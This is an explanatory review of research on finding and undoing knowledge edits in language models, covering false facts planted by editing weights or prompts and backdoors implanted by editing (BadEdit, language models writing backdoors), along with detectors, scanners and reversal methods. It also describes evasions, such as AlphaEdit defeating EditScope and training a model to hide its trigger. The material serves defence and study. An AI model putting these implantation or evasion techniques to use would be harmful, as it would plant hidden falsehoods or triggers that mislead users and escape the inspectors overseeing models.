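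An inspector won't normally have 63 known edits from the suspect model to train on, but they can edit their own copy of the base model, train the classifier on those edits, and apply it to the suspect model. *Has this Fact been Edited?* tested this on edited, instruction-tuned versions of both models, and performance barely changed. On the tuned GPT-J, the CounterFact scores were 92.5 for ROME, 79.1 for MEMIT and 69.6 for MALMEN.

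The attacker's facts may also be very different from the inspector's training examples. When the researchers trained the classifier on one collection and tested it on the other, ROME scores stayed between 83 and 91 and MEMIT scores between 70 and 77. MALMEN scores were 25.9 on GPT-J and 6.8 on GPT2-XL when the classifier was trained on zsRE and tested on CounterFact. On a balanced test, a score of 6.8 means the classifier caught at most 7% of the edits.

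### Why most alarms would be false

Real attackers do not edit half of a model's facts. The paper reports 91.2% precision and 90.2% recall for ROME on GPT-J and CounterFact. At those rates, the classifier would raise about 90 correct alarms and 8.7 false ones on 100 edited and 100 unedited facts, a false-alarm rate of 8.7%. This calculation is based on the paper's figures but does not appear in it.

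Suppose an inspector checks 10,000 facts, of which an attacker has edited 10. The classifier would catch nine of the edits, but it would also flag 8.7% of the 9,990 unedited facts, or about 870. Only nine of the roughly 880 flagged facts would be edits. Even with the best result in the table, for ROME on zsRE, only about 10 of 150 flagged facts would be edits.

At the same false-alarm rate, an unedited model would also produce about 870 alarms, so the number of alarms is almost no evidence of tampering. *Has this Fact been Edited?* leaves to future work the question of whether a model has been edited at all.

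The classifier is more useful for deciding what to check first. Looking up 880 answers takes much less work than looking up 10,000, but it misses one edit in ten. An inspector could also start with answers they already know are wrong, since edits should be more common among them. If the classifier flags one of these, it makes sense to investigate unauthorized changes more closely than bad training data.

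Like KSTER, the classifier can only find edits to facts on the inspector's list. The inspector also has to know which editing method the attacker used, because the researchers trained and tested the classifier on edits made with the same method. They excluded edits that failed on a paraphrase, so the scores don't cover edits that work only on the attacker's exact wording.

Edits are much harder to detect when the inspector doesn't know which method made them. Mao and colleagues trained similar classifiers on GPT2-XL and detected ROME and MEMIT edits with high accuracy, but found that such detectors generalize poorly to editing methods not seen in training. An inspector could train one classifier for each known method, but each would add false alarms, and all of them might miss edits made with a new method.

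### Identifying the type of edit

Detecting an edit doesn't show that it was malicious, since maintainers edit models too. Li and colleagues therefore tried to identify the type of edit behind an answer. Their benchmark, KETIBench, contains 1,432 samples, 275 of them unedited. The edited samples include benign factual updates and four harmful types (five, according to the paper's abstract): misinformation, bias, offensive content, and "behavioral misleading", such as encouraging someone to start a fire.

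They made the edits in Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 2 13B, Qwen 2.5 7B and GPT2-XL using GRACE, FT-M (which trains a single feed-forward layer on the new answers) and UnKE (which edits free-form text). They then trained eight classifiers to assign one of six labels, the five edit types or "non-edited". Five classifiers used the model's final hidden state. The other three processed the question and answer with BERT, a small language model that turns text into numerical features, and two of these also used the output probabilities. The mean F1 score was 74.5.

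Much of this score may not come from detecting edits. A BERT classifier that saw only the text scored 82.1 on Qwen edited with FT-M. The two classifiers that also used probabilities scored 81.7 and 80.9, and the best one using hidden states scored 76.7. A classifier can label a racist answer as bias from its text alone, whether the answer came from an edit or from the training data. It could also infer the label from the question, because the harmful edits and the unedited questions on harmful topics came from different collections.

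UnKE failed completely on GPT2-XL. The model gave the intended answers 1.4% of the time both before and after editing, yet the best classifier scored 80.9. Li and colleagues take such results to mean that failed edits leave traces that reveal the editor's intentions. A simpler explanation is that the classifier sorted the questions by topic.

Their own results on unedited models favor the simpler explanation. A classifier that detected traces of editing should have labeled nearly every answer "non-edited", but most F1 scores fell below 13. These scores exaggerate the failure because they are averages over several labels, only one of which was ever correct. Even so, working back from the averages shows that the classifiers flagged more than half of the answers as edits in 21 of 24 tests.

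Output probabilities provided some extra information. The best classifier that used them missed about 13 edits per test, compared with 34 for the one that used text alone. But it raised more false alarms, about 31 compared with 24, on roughly 83 unedited samples.

The same problem affects an encouraging result about unseen editing methods. When Li and colleagues trained classifiers on one method and tested them on another, performance stayed above 60% of its usual level in 111 of 144 comparisons. But topics stay the same whichever method the attacker uses, so a classifier that relies on topic would also transfer. The result therefore does little to offset the poor generalization that Mao and colleagues found. A better benchmark would use the same questions in both groups, with the answers edited in one copy of the model and left alone in another.

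### Edits hidden in the prompt

The in-context edit that a dishonest service adds to a user's question can be far longer than the question. In *How to Make LLMs Forget* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), the added text is a long series of examples. Each gives a "new fact", a prompt and an answer, and many of the answers follow the new fact even when it is false. One such text makes the model output English instead of French as the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux.

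A logistic regression classifier was trained to detect these edits from only the ten highest next-token probabilities. The dataset contained 2,000 questions with the editing text and the same 2,000 without it, and half of the data was used for training. On the other half, the F1 score was 86.5 for GPT2-XL, 82.8 for GPT-J and 83.0 for Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama result implies false alarms on about 21% of the questions without the editing text.

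However, the classifier may have learned to recognize long prompts rather than edits. The unedited questions averaged 8 tokens, while the edited prompts averaged 877. That many tokens of examples in a fixed format could change a model's confidence even if every example were true. Many legitimate services also add long instructions or retrieved documents to their users' questions, so the false-alarm rate in practice could be much higher. A fair test would add equally long text to the unedited questions without changing the fact being asked about.

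If the inspector knows which model the service uses and can query it directly, it is simpler to ask the service and the model the same question and compare their answers. An unexplained difference shows which answers to examine, though it doesn't prove malice. The number of tokens processed would also reveal a long addition to the input, if the service reports it honestly.

### Making the model ignore the added text

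Youssef and colleagues also tried to recover the original answer while the editing text was still in the prompt. Between that text and the question, they placed one or more "reversal tokens" meant to make the model disregard whatever comes before them. These tokens can be continuous (freely adjustable lists of numbers that match no word) or discrete (ordinary entries in the model's vocabulary).

The training leaves the model's weights fixed and adjusts only the reversal tokens. For continuous tokens, it minimizes a loss with two parts:

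Loss = KL(P_r ‖ P_o) + KL(P_n ‖ P_o)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. P_o is the model's next-token distribution given the question alone. P_r is the distribution given the editing text, the reversal tokens and the question, and P_n is the distribution given the reversal tokens and the question, without any edit. Minimizing the first part cancels the edit, and minimizing the second keeps the reversal tokens from changing normal answers.

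With continuous tokens, the edited Llama 3.1 predicted the same next token as the original model for about 84% of the edited questions, compared with 0.6% without them. A single reversal token worked almost as well as ten. GPT-J reached about 81%, while GPT2-XL averaged 67% and varied widely between training runs. The tokens also changed about 9% of Llama 3.1's answers to unedited questions and about 16% of GPT2-XL's.

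Youssef and colleagues suggest limiting this damage by adding the tokens only when the detector flags an edit. If the detector's errors are independent of the reversal errors, the combination would restore about 72% of the edited answers on Llama 3.1 and change about 2% of the normal ones. This estimate assumes the detector's scores are accurate, despite the difference in prompt length.

Ordinary vocabulary tokens, which a user could type, restored under 1% of answers on Llama 3.1. They sometimes worked on the older models, mainly when the search found the special token that marks the beginning of a text. That token alone restored 76% of answers on GPT2-XL and 61% on GPT-J, presumably because the text that followed it in training was unrelated to what came before.

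Continuous tokens reverse edits best, but the victim of a dishonest service cannot use them through a text interface because they require access to the model's internal input format. The company running the model could add a trained reversal token to the vocabulary for users to put before their questions, but the dishonest service could delete the token or put its own text after the question.

Reversal is also less reliable for other kinds of edits. In one set of multi-step questions, the added text stated the new facts without the long series of examples. On these questions, continuous tokens restored nearly all answers on GPT-J but only about 64% on Llama 3.1. Mao and colleagues found that reversal was partial, unstable and sensitive to how they prompted the model.

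### Undoing weight edits with a prompt

A similar technique can recover original answers from a model whose weights an attacker has edited, because the old fact often survives the edit. Holmov and colleagues found evidence that ROME and MEMIT create an exaggerated signal that draws attention in later layers, suppressing the original fact without erasing it.

In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) trained a single prefix of 16 continuous tokens to restore the suppressed facts. Their method, MEMENTO, trains the prefix on 1,000 facts that they had edited themselves. The training rewards the original object, penalizes the edited one, keeps the output close to that of the unedited model, and limits changes on unrelated text. They then tested the prefix on 1,000 other edited facts. Across three models and five editing methods, the edited model's top prediction with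 the prefix matched the unedited model's for 80% of these facts.

They also searched for a prefix made of ordinary text, which restored 49%. This is far more than the vocabulary tokens restored against in-context edits on Llama 3.1, and an inspector could send such a prefix through any text interface. Finding it still requires the weights of an edited model and a list of known edits. An inspector could produce both by editing their own copy of the base model, but the prefix would then have to transfer to the suspect model.

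A changed answer would not prove that the suspect model had been edited, because a prefix of this kind can correct a model's original errors as well as planted ones. MEMENTO also improved factual recall in unedited models, by 53.9% relative to ordinary prompting.

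## Finding and undoing edits from the altered weights alone

An inspector may have a model's altered weights but no trusted original to compare them with and no list of suspect facts. This could happen if an employee tampered with a company's model and the company had kept no earlier copy. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef and colleagues use the weights alone to look for the edited layer, identify the object that the attacker inserted, and restore the original answers. Most of their experiments use single ROME edits of CounterFact facts in GPT2-XL, GPT-J, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

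### Finding the edited layer

A ROME update pushes each row of the edited matrix either along a single vector or directly against it. In the GPT models, more than 80% of the rows move in the same direction, which makes them more alike. The inspector measures this by averaging the cosine similarity of every pair of rows. In GPT2-XL, the average was about 0.00009 before editing and between 0.006 and 0.018 afterwards, depending on the relation. The edited matrix therefore stands out clearly from the matrices in the model's other layers.

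This test fails on Llama 3, where about half the rows move each way and the average stays close to zero.

A second test measures how much the model's output depends on the largest rank-one pieces of the matrix, taken from its singular value decomposition. Youssef and colleagues removed the largest piece, then the two largest, and so on up to 15. They had each version of the model, including the intact one, continue 100 random Wikipedia passages by five tokens. On GPT-J, each passage received an average of 2.46 different continuations when the matrix contained an edit and 1.37 when it didn't. The difference was smaller on Llama 3, where the averages were 1.84 with an edit and 1.36 without.

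The paper doesn't report how often this test would misjudge a matrix. It also compares each edited matrix with its unedited version. An inspector without the original could only compare the matrix with those in other layers, which may differ for reasons unrelated to editing. The inspector could sensibly start with the layers that public editing toolkits such as EasyEdit change by default, though an attacker can choose others.

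### Recovering the edited object

Once the inspector has found the edited matrix, EditScope can often recover the inserted object from it. A model normally needs a prompt about the subject to produce that object. EditScope replaces the prompt with five new tokens whose numerical representations are random and fixed, so only the edited matrix can determine which object the model outputs.

The training set has 600 matrices, each with one known edit, from 20 relations. The training program puts one matrix at a time into the model, feeds in the five tokens, and adjusts the other weights in a single layer until the model outputs the right object. The inspector then puts in the suspect matrix and reads the model's output. The table shows how often this output was correct.

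| Editing method | Model | Relations used in training | New relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT2-XL | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| ROME | GPT-J | 97.6% | 94.4% |
| ROME | Llama 3 8B | 96.5% | 91.2% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2% | 87.5% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2% | 83.4% |
| MEMIT | Mistral 7B | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| AlphaEdit | GPT2-XL | 1.9% | 0.3% |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 8B | 2.8% | 0.1% |

EditScope also identified more than 99% of the objects inserted by MEND in the two GPT models. Youssef and colleagues attribute its success to the same overconfidence that makes edited answers detectable from a model's output probabilities. An attacker can defeat EditScope by using AlphaEdit, which makes the edited object less prominent.

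The researchers made EditScope's 600 training matrices by editing the original model. An inspector without the original would have to make practice edits in the suspect model, so every training matrix would also contain the attacker's edit. The experiments don't show whether EditScope would still work in that case. EditScope also can't show that an edit exists, because it outputs an object for any matrix, including an unedited one.

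An inspector who knows only the object, such as "Philadelphia", still can't identify which fact the attacker changed. Youssef and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to predict the relation from a compressed version of the edited matrix. When choosing between two relations, it was right 99% of the time on GPT2-XL and 92% on Llama 3. With 30 relations, its accuracy fell to 65% and 27%, compared with about 4% for the baseline. Knowing the object and relation would greatly shorten the list of facts to check, but the inspector would still have to find the subject.

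### Removing the largest pieces

The inspector can try to remove an edit without knowing what it says. The singular value decomposition writes the edited matrix as

W' = σ₁a₁b₁ᵀ + σ₂a₂b₂ᵀ + … + σᵣaᵣbᵣᵀ

where each a and b is a vector of length one and the singular values σ run from largest to smallest. Youssef and colleagues replace W' with a bottom-rank approximation, which leaves out the k largest pieces:

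W̃ₖ = σₖ₊₁aₖ₊₁bₖ₊₁ᵀ + … + σᵣaᵣbᵣᵀ

Dropping pieces of the altered weights undoes an edit if the edit is concentrated in those pieces. In GPT2-XL, the largest piece points in almost the same direction as the ROME update, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. In Llama 3, the edit is spread over several pieces, and none of them has an average similarity above 0.37.

The table gives results for 310 ROME edits. Reversal accuracy is the share of edited facts for which the repaired model's next token matches the original model's. Editing accuracy is the share for which the model still gives the edited object. The last column shows the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model's next-token probabilities, before and after repair.

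| Model | Reversal accuracy at k = 1 | Best reversal accuracy | Editing accuracy at best k | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 87% | 94.5% (k = 11) | 1% | 6.04 → 0.01 |
| GPT-J | 32% | 80.0% (k = 14) | 2% | 11.57 → 0.22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5% | 80.0% (k = 15) | 6% | 10.07 → 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32% | 62.9% (k = 13) | 26% | 8.99 → 1.62 |

The repair did little harm to the models' general abilities in the one setting where the researchers checked this. With k = 15, repaired Llama 3 models did about as well as edited ones on six standard language tasks.

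Reversal accuracy somewhat overstates how many facts are restored, because it is based on only the first token of the output. The original GPT-J continued "Malha, in" with "the state of São", and the repaired model continued it with "the north of the country". This counts as a success because both begin with "the". In a plainer failure, the repaired Qwen2.5 still named Nissan as the maker of the BMW 5 Series. The repaired Llama 3 no longer gave the singer Doug Paisley the false Belgian citizenship, but it called him a citizen of the United States, whereas the original model had answered Canada.

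Other editing methods are harder to reverse. For single MEMIT edits, the best reversal accuracy was 55% on Qwen2.5 (k = 33) and 75% on Mistral 7B (k = 54). AlphaEdit reached 81% on GPT2-XL (k = 475) and 64% on Llama 3 (k = 2,162). Each edited matrix in Llama 3 has at most 4,096 pieces, so this meant discarding more than half of them. The check on general abilities didn't cover removing that many. Larger batches made little difference for AlphaEdit, but a batch of 1,000 MEMIT edits lowered the best accuracy to 47% on Qwen2.5 and 67% on Mistral.

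Youssef and colleagues found the best k by comparing the repaired model's answers with the original's, which a real inspector cannot do. For ROME edits, an inspector could use k = 15, which came within 1.3 percentage points of the best result on all four models. Other methods are much more sensitive to the choice of k. For MEND edits in GPT-J, k = 1 restored 71% of the original tokens, but k = 2 restored only 11%. An inspector who doesn't know which method the attacker used therefore has little basis for choosing k. If they already suspect a particular answer, they could raise k until it changes, but the new answer might be wrong too.

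### Why the size of the edit matters

A two-by-two example shows what can go wrong. Let the original matrix be diag(1, 5), with 1 and 5 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each diagonal entry corresponds to one of the matrix's rank-one pieces. Suppose the 1 encodes the fact under attack and the 5 encodes unrelated knowledge.

A large edit adds 10 to the first entry of diag(1, 5), which gives diag(11, 5). Dropping the largest piece, now the 11, leaves diag(0, 5). This removes the edit and keeps the unrelated knowledge, but it also removes the original 1. The inspector cannot restore the 1 because diag(11, 5) doesn't show how much of the 11 was there before the edit.

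Suppose a small edit adds 2 to the first entry of diag(1, 5), giving diag(3, 5). The largest component is the 5, which the edit did not change. Dropping it leaves diag(3, 0), which destroys the unrelated knowledge and keeps the edit. Dropping both components removes the edit along with everything else in the matrix.

ROME edits in GPT2-XL resemble the large edit, while AlphaEdit's are more like the small one. Real matrices have thousands of pieces, so removing a few that aren't part of the edit usually does less harm than in this example. On GPT-J, removing up to 15 pieces from an unedited matrix left most of the Wikipedia continuations unchanged, which suggests that mistakenly repairing such a matrix would have only a modest effect.

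### Reversing some edits and keeping others

A bottom-rank approximation also removes legitimate edits, such as a maintainer's corrections of outdated facts. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method intended to reverse only the edits that the inspector selects. The method needs a list of the subjects and relations to reverse, but not the original model or a list of the edits to keep.

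The method modifies the largest pieces of the edited matrix instead of deleting them. It replaces each of the top 256 pieces σabᵀ in GPT2-XL, or the top 512 in larger models, with σãb̃ᵀ. To get ã, it multiplies each entry of a by its own "gate", a number between 0 and 1, and rescales the result to the original length of a. It computes b̃ from b in the same way and leaves the smaller pieces unchanged.

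Training adjusts the gates to minimize

Loss = λ₁ · KL(P_ref ‖ P_rev) + λ₂ · D

Here P_rev is the gated model's next-token distribution on the selected facts. P_ref comes from a reference model with all the top pieces removed, which stands in for the missing original. Locate-and-edit methods insert their facts at the last token of the subject's name, and D measures how much the gates change the matrix's output at other tokens. Including D preserves many of the retained edits. Without it, the share of them that still gave the same next token in GPT2-XL fell from 74% to 23%.

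Jiang and colleagues made 100 edits in each model and reversed 50 of them. They compared the gates with a simpler approach that uses AlphaEdit to write the reference model's answers back into the edited model. The table gives the results for ROME edits, tested on rewordings of the original prompts. It shows how often the next token matched the original model's for reversed facts and the edited model's for retained facts.

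| Model and collection | Reversed, gates | Reversed, re-editing | Retained, gates | Retained, re-editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, CounterFact | 96% | 85% | 74% | 85% |
| Llama 3, CounterFact | 76% | 76% | 84% | 91% |
| GPT2-XL, zsRE | 97% | 99% | 77% | 47% |
| Llama 3, zsRE | 73% | 61% | 87% | 86% |

Neither approach is better overall, and each figure averages only two runs. The gates' clearest advantage is on zsRE in GPT2-XL, where re-editing damaged more than half of the edits it should have kept. But re-editing works better for undoing a single falsehood. When Jiang and colleagues reversed one zsRE fact at a time in Llama 3, re-editing restored 77% of the original tokens, compared with 66% for the gates, and preserved more than 99% of the other edits.

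The gates also work less well on the attacker's exact wording than the table suggests. On CounterFact, before any repair, the edited models matched the originals on 21% of the rewordings in GPT2-XL and 28% in Llama 3. They never matched on the exact editing prompts, and the gates raised the match rate there to only 59% in GPT2-XL and 46% in Llama 3. Edits spread over several layers were even harder to undo. For AlphaEdit in Llama 3, the gates restored 50% of the selected CounterFact answers and kept 57% of the other edits.

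The inspector also has to know which facts to reverse. The classifiers that detect edited facts would supply a list with many false alarms, and Jiang and colleagues didn't test how these errors affect the repair. The quality of the reference model also limits the results, because the gates learn to copy its answers even when those answers are wrong.

### Whether the original facts survive

In the two-by-two example, removing the large edit also destroyed the original value, yet GPT2-XL usually gave its original answer again after the same kind of repair. This makes sense if the model also stores the fact elsewhere.

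Holmov and colleagues provide the best evidence for this explanation. They trained a single mask that sets the same entries in the edited matrix to zero whichever fact the attacker changed. For ROME, it zeroed 10% of the entries in GPT2-XL and Llama 3.2 3B and about 15% in Qwen2.5 7B. They trained it on 3,000 edits and tested it on 1,700 others involving the same ten relations. With the mask, the edited model's top prediction matched the original model's for 77% of the test facts in GPT2-XL, 72% in Llama 3.2 and 66% in Qwen2.5. The figures for MEMIT were 78%, 65% and 60%.

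A mask that only deletes entries can't contain the answers to 1,700 facts that weren't used to train it, so most of those answers must have remained somewhere in the model. MEMENTO's success with a prompt prefix also suggests this.

The evidence is weaker for relations that weren't in the mask's training data. The mask reversed 77% of ROME edits to these relations in GPT2-XL and 59% in Llama 3.2, but an edit counted as reversed if the original object was more likely than the edited one. A mask could achieve that by suppressing the edited object without restoring the original as the model's answer. Holmov and colleagues didn't test AlphaEdit or the meta-learning methods.

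Training the mask requires the original model's outputs and the original objects, so an inspector without the original model can't train it directly. The inspector could instead make practice edits in the suspect model, train a mask using the model's answers before those edits as the originals, and hope that the mask also removes the attacker's edit. This is plausible if all ROME edits depend on the same entries, but the experiments don't test this approach.

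### How hard weight edits are to reverse

Mao and colleagues are more pessimistic in EditRisk-Bench, their May 2026 benchmark, describing weight edits as "difficult to revert without access to original model states". However, they report trying to reverse only in-context edits, using prompts, and they don't discuss bottom-rank approximations.

Youssef and colleagues measured weight repair under favorable conditions, since they knew which matrices contained the edits and could use the original answers to find the best k. Even so, their results show that the pessimistic view is wrong for ROME edits in GPT2-XL, where removing only the largest piece restored 87% of the original tokens. That view is more reasonable for AlphaEdit in Llama 3, where even the best k left more than a third of the tokens unrestored.

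Removing a falsehood is easier than recovering the original answer. With k = 15, Llama 3 still gave the edited object for 6% of the ROME edits and matched the original model's next token for 80%. For the remaining 14% or so, it gave neither. If the inspector knows which facts these are, they can look up the correct answers and add them with new edits.

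## Whether backdoor defenses catch backdoors implanted by editing

A backdoor stays hidden until its trigger, such as a rare word, appears in the input, whereas a false fact shows up whenever someone asks about it. An inspector who doesn't know the trigger could ask thousands of questions without seeing anything wrong.

Attackers usually implant backdoors by adding poisoned examples to a model's training data. *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) showed that they can use knowledge editing instead. Its method builds on MEMIT and links a trigger to a chosen output, much as an ordinary edit links a subject to a new object. It needed only 15 example inputs and took about two minutes on GPT2-XL. On GPT-J, the model's accuracy at judging the sentiment of movie reviews was 64.2% before the edit and 64.3% afterwards. But the edited model called every review containing the trigger negative, so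 the attack success rate (the share of triggered inputs that produce the intended output) was 100%.

Researchers developed most backdoor defenses with poisoned training in mind, so some of the assumptions behind them don't hold for an edited model.

### Filtering training data and inputs

One kind of defense searches the training data for poisoned examples. It assumes that the defender has the data and that the backdoor came from it. Li, Li and colleagues point out that this defense doesn't apply to BadEdit, because the attacker never puts poisoned examples into a dataset that anyone else uses.

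A newer attack needs no examples. Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, gave general-purpose language models the weights of a smaller target model and a plain-language description of the backdoor they wanted. The editing models had no task data and couldn't run the target. GPT-6 Astra still implanted a backdoor in a version of Qwen2.5-0.5B that sorts news articles by topic, by changing 0.02% of its weights. The edited model labeled every triggered test article as sports, while its accuracy on ordinary articles fell only from 94.8% to 94.5%. Of the five editing models, only GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three targets in the study.

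Other defenses filter the inputs. ONION, for example, looks for words that seem out of place in a sentence. According to *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), it worked well against five attacks on BiLSTM and BERT, two older types of language model.

An input filter could work on an edited model, because it doesn't depend on how the backdoor got there. But it relies on the trigger looking odd. BadEdit's default trigger was a meaningless pair of letters, which a filter would probably catch. Two common English words also worked as triggers on GPT2-XL, with success rates of 86% to 92%, and would be much harder to spot. The robustness tests in the *BadEdit* paper don't include an input filter.

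### Fine-tuning on clean data

A defender can fine-tune a suspect model on clean examples to try to overwrite a backdoor, without knowing the trigger or having the original weights. Li, Li and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their edited models on the full clean dataset for the task they had attacked. The table compares their results with Cheng and colleagues' results for 1,000 ordinary facts edited with MEMIT. Each entry gives the success rate before and after fine-tuning all the model's weights.

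| Model | Backdoor, movie reviews | Backdoor, news topics | MEMIT facts (zsRE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 100% → 100% | 99.95% → 99.9% | 78% → 81% |
| GPT-J | 100% → 89% | 100% → 85% | 99% → 99% |
| Llama 2 7B | 98% → not reported | 99% → not reported | 51% → 10% |

The backdoors survived the training well in both models tested. Li, Li and colleagues had chosen rare triggers partly because training does not penalize the model for responding to a trigger that never appears in the clean examples.

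However, this result may be specific to GPT2-XL and GPT-J. Ordinary MEMIT edits also survived full fine-tuning in those two models, but in Llama 2 fine-tuning destroyed most of them, even though the training data was unrelated to the edited facts. Fine-tuning might remove a backdoor edited into Llama 2 just as easily.

It is also unclear which layers an inspector should train. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, found that freezing the layers associated with an edit helps the edit survive fine-tuning, which suggests training those layers to remove it. But Cheng and colleagues found that training only the unedited layers removed more edits than training all layers. Both studies measured edited facts, not backdoors.

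Backdoors from poisoned training can be just as persistent. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained backdoors into 17 small models and then fine-tuned each for one pass through clean data. The average attack success rate fell only from 100% to 99%. An inspector who doesn't know the trigger couldn't measure the success rate, so they wouldn't know whether the fine-tuning had worked.

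Rounding the weights is a defense that takes less work. Tanveer implanted backdoors by changing weights directly, without poisoned training data, and then rounded them to 8-bit precision. In all three models whose backdoor worked before rounding, the trigger no longer produced the full target text, though Phi-2 still produced the first two-thirds of it. An attacker who expected rounding might design a backdoor that survives it, but Tanveer didn't test this.

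### BadEdit on newer models

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reran BadEdit on Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B, and found it much weaker. Its success rate was 40% for news topics on Llama 3.2 3B and at most 21% in the other five tests, including two where it was zero.

They suggest that the effect of editing two layers fades as it passes through the many later layers of a modern model. This is hard to reconcile with the original results, because GPT2-XL has 48 layers, while the three newer models have between 16 and 36. BadEdit also succeeded at least 96% of the time on Llama 2 13B, where it edited only two layers. Perhaps the attack needed more tuning for the newer models.

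Some of the new figures are also unreliable. After the edit, Llama 3.2 3B classified only 49.9% of movie reviews without the trigger correctly, which is no better than chance. The success rates count only examples that the model had classified correctly, so some of them may depend on very few examples. The result for Qwen3 on movie reviews is more informative, because the model classified 82% of reviews without the trigger correctly and the attack succeeded only 11% of the time.

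The rerun suggests that an attacker can't rely on BadEdit working unchanged on a new model. But Tanveer's method implanted working triggers in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, so newer models are not immune to edited backdoors.

Li, Liu and colleagues also tested whether three defenses made the models more resistant when applied before the edit. BackdoorAlign, which trains a model on safe responses, reduced the 40% success rate to zero. Vaccine, which trains a model to withstand disturbances to its internal representations, raised the success rate for movie reviews on Llama 3.2 1B from 21% to 40%. These tests don't show whether either defense would remove a backdoor already in the model.

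### Reconstructing the trigger

An inspector who finds the trigger can confirm the backdoor and block it. Most methods for reconstructing triggers run the model on many candidate inputs and search for one that causes suspicious behavior. In principle, this should work regardless of how the attacker implanted the backdoor.

There are too many possible triggers to try them all. Khilar cites results from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition, in which gradient-based searches recovered about 16% of the triggers on one family of models. Sampling random sentences recovered about as many. *BadLLM-TG* (2026), which uses a language model to generate candidate triggers, reduced the success rates of four attacks to between 8% and 29%. The attacks used words, sentences, grammatical patterns and writing styles as triggers, but none implanted its backdoor by editing.

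Other methods rely on memorization, because a model trained on poisoned examples may repeat parts of them when it generates text freely. Khilar describes a 2026 method by Bullwinkel and colleagues that detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms. Tanveer ran a similar but simpler test on two altered versions of Llama 3.2 3B. The version trained on poisoned data produced its target phrase in 31 of 39 generations but never produced its trigger. The version with a backdoor edited into three feed-forward matrices produced neither.

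This result makes sense because the edited model was never trained on poisoned examples that it could repeat. The test covers only one model of each kind, and a backdoor edited into another model's embedding table (the numerical representations of its tokens) gave different results. Still, the test is direct evidence that a method that catches backdoors from poisoned training can miss one implanted by editing.

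### Inspecting the weights

An inspector who has the original model should be able to find an edited backdoor as easily as an edited fact by subtracting the original weights. BadEdit computes its update from at most 15 ordinary inputs and 15 triggered copies, so the change to each matrix has a rank of at most 30. Tanveer built a backdoor of this kind in GPT-2, and one rank-one component accounted for almost all of the difference from the original weights.

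The size of the changes is less useful than their shape and location. Tanveer flagged matrix rows whose change was more than 3 standard deviations above the mean. The largest score was 20.4 for the edited Llama 3.2 3B, 14.6 for the version trained on poisoned data and 14.1 for a benign fine-tune, so this test would flag all three models. But the edit changed only three matrices, while each of the other two models differed from the original in 196.

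Tanveer's scanner can also work without the original. It inserts rare and special tokens into prompts and looks for unusual activity inside the model. It then searches the outputs for requests to take actions, such as running a program or downloading a file, but does not carry them out. It labels the model "backdoored" if it finds a clear request of this kind and "suspicious" if the evidence is weaker.

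On 22 models, the scanner gave these results:

| Models | Backdoored | Suspicious | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 with a backdoor | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 17 without one | 0 | 17 | 0 |

When the scanner labels a model "backdoored", it provides evidence a person can check. In Llama 3.1 8B, it found six tokens that made the model ask to open the calculator. The label "suspicious" is almost uninformative, since every clean model received it. The results probably overstate the scanner's accuracy, because Tanveer had refined its rules on these same models and some of the backdoored models were variants of each other.

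The scanner is poorly suited to detecting backdoors that don't request actions. It labeled the BadEdit-style GPT-2 only "suspicious" because the trigger produced harmless text. A backdoor that makes a model call a good review negative or repeat a political falsehood would probably get the same label as a clean model.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar found a way to recover part of a trigger without running the suspect model. The inspector needs the base model and about six honest fine-tunes of it, one of which serves as a reference. For each token k in the vocabulary, the inspector calculates

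σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW·x(k)‖, and z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

Here x(k) is the base model's representation of the token at a given layer, and ΔW is the difference between the suspect's weights and the reference's. A large σ means fine-tuning strongly changed how the layer responds to that token. Some tokens score highly in every fine-tune, so the inspector calculates z by subtracting the token's average score among honest fine-tunes, μ, and dividing by the standard deviation of those scores, s. The token with the highest z in the early layers is the best guess at part of the trigger. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method returned "ledger".

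The defense recovered part of the trigger from all 14 ordinary backdoors in SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. It failed completely against an attacker who trained the model to keep the trigger's score low, and this evasion didn't weaken the backdoor.

Khilar then compared two ways to use the recovered token, on six backdoors in SmolLM2-360M. Changing the weights so that the early layers ignored the token cut the mean attack success rate from 1.00 to 0.10. Deleting the token from prompts cut it to 0.05 and preserved slightly more of the model's normal accuracy (0.88 compared with 0.86). But the weight change stays with the model when someone shares it, whereas everyone who runs the model has to filter the token out of prompts themselves.

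These backdoors came from fine-tuning on poisoned data, so the results apply to edited backdoors only by analogy. The analogy is weak for BadEdit because Khilar's method examines the matrices that receive a token's representation, while BadEdit changes the matrix that produces the feed-forward block's output. If BadEdit were the only change to a model, every matrix the method examines would be identical to the original, so the method would have nothing to rank.

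KSTER, which recovers edited subjects from an update matrix, may be easier to adapt because it uses the matrix that BadEdit changes. An inspector could check whether the keys of candidate triggers lie in the space recovered from the update. Li, Li and colleagues report that a trigger's representation, unlike a subject's key, varies greatly with its context, so the match would probably be less exact than for facts. Sun and colleagues tested KSTER only on facts.

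### Using fact-level methods on backdoors

In the studies that introduced fact-level classifiers and bottom-rank approximations, Youssef and colleagues tested both methods on edited facts, not on backdoors.

A fact-level classifier would probably help little, because there is no reason to expect a backdoored model to show unusual confidence when the trigger is absent. An inspector who already knows the trigger can see the backdoor's effect directly.

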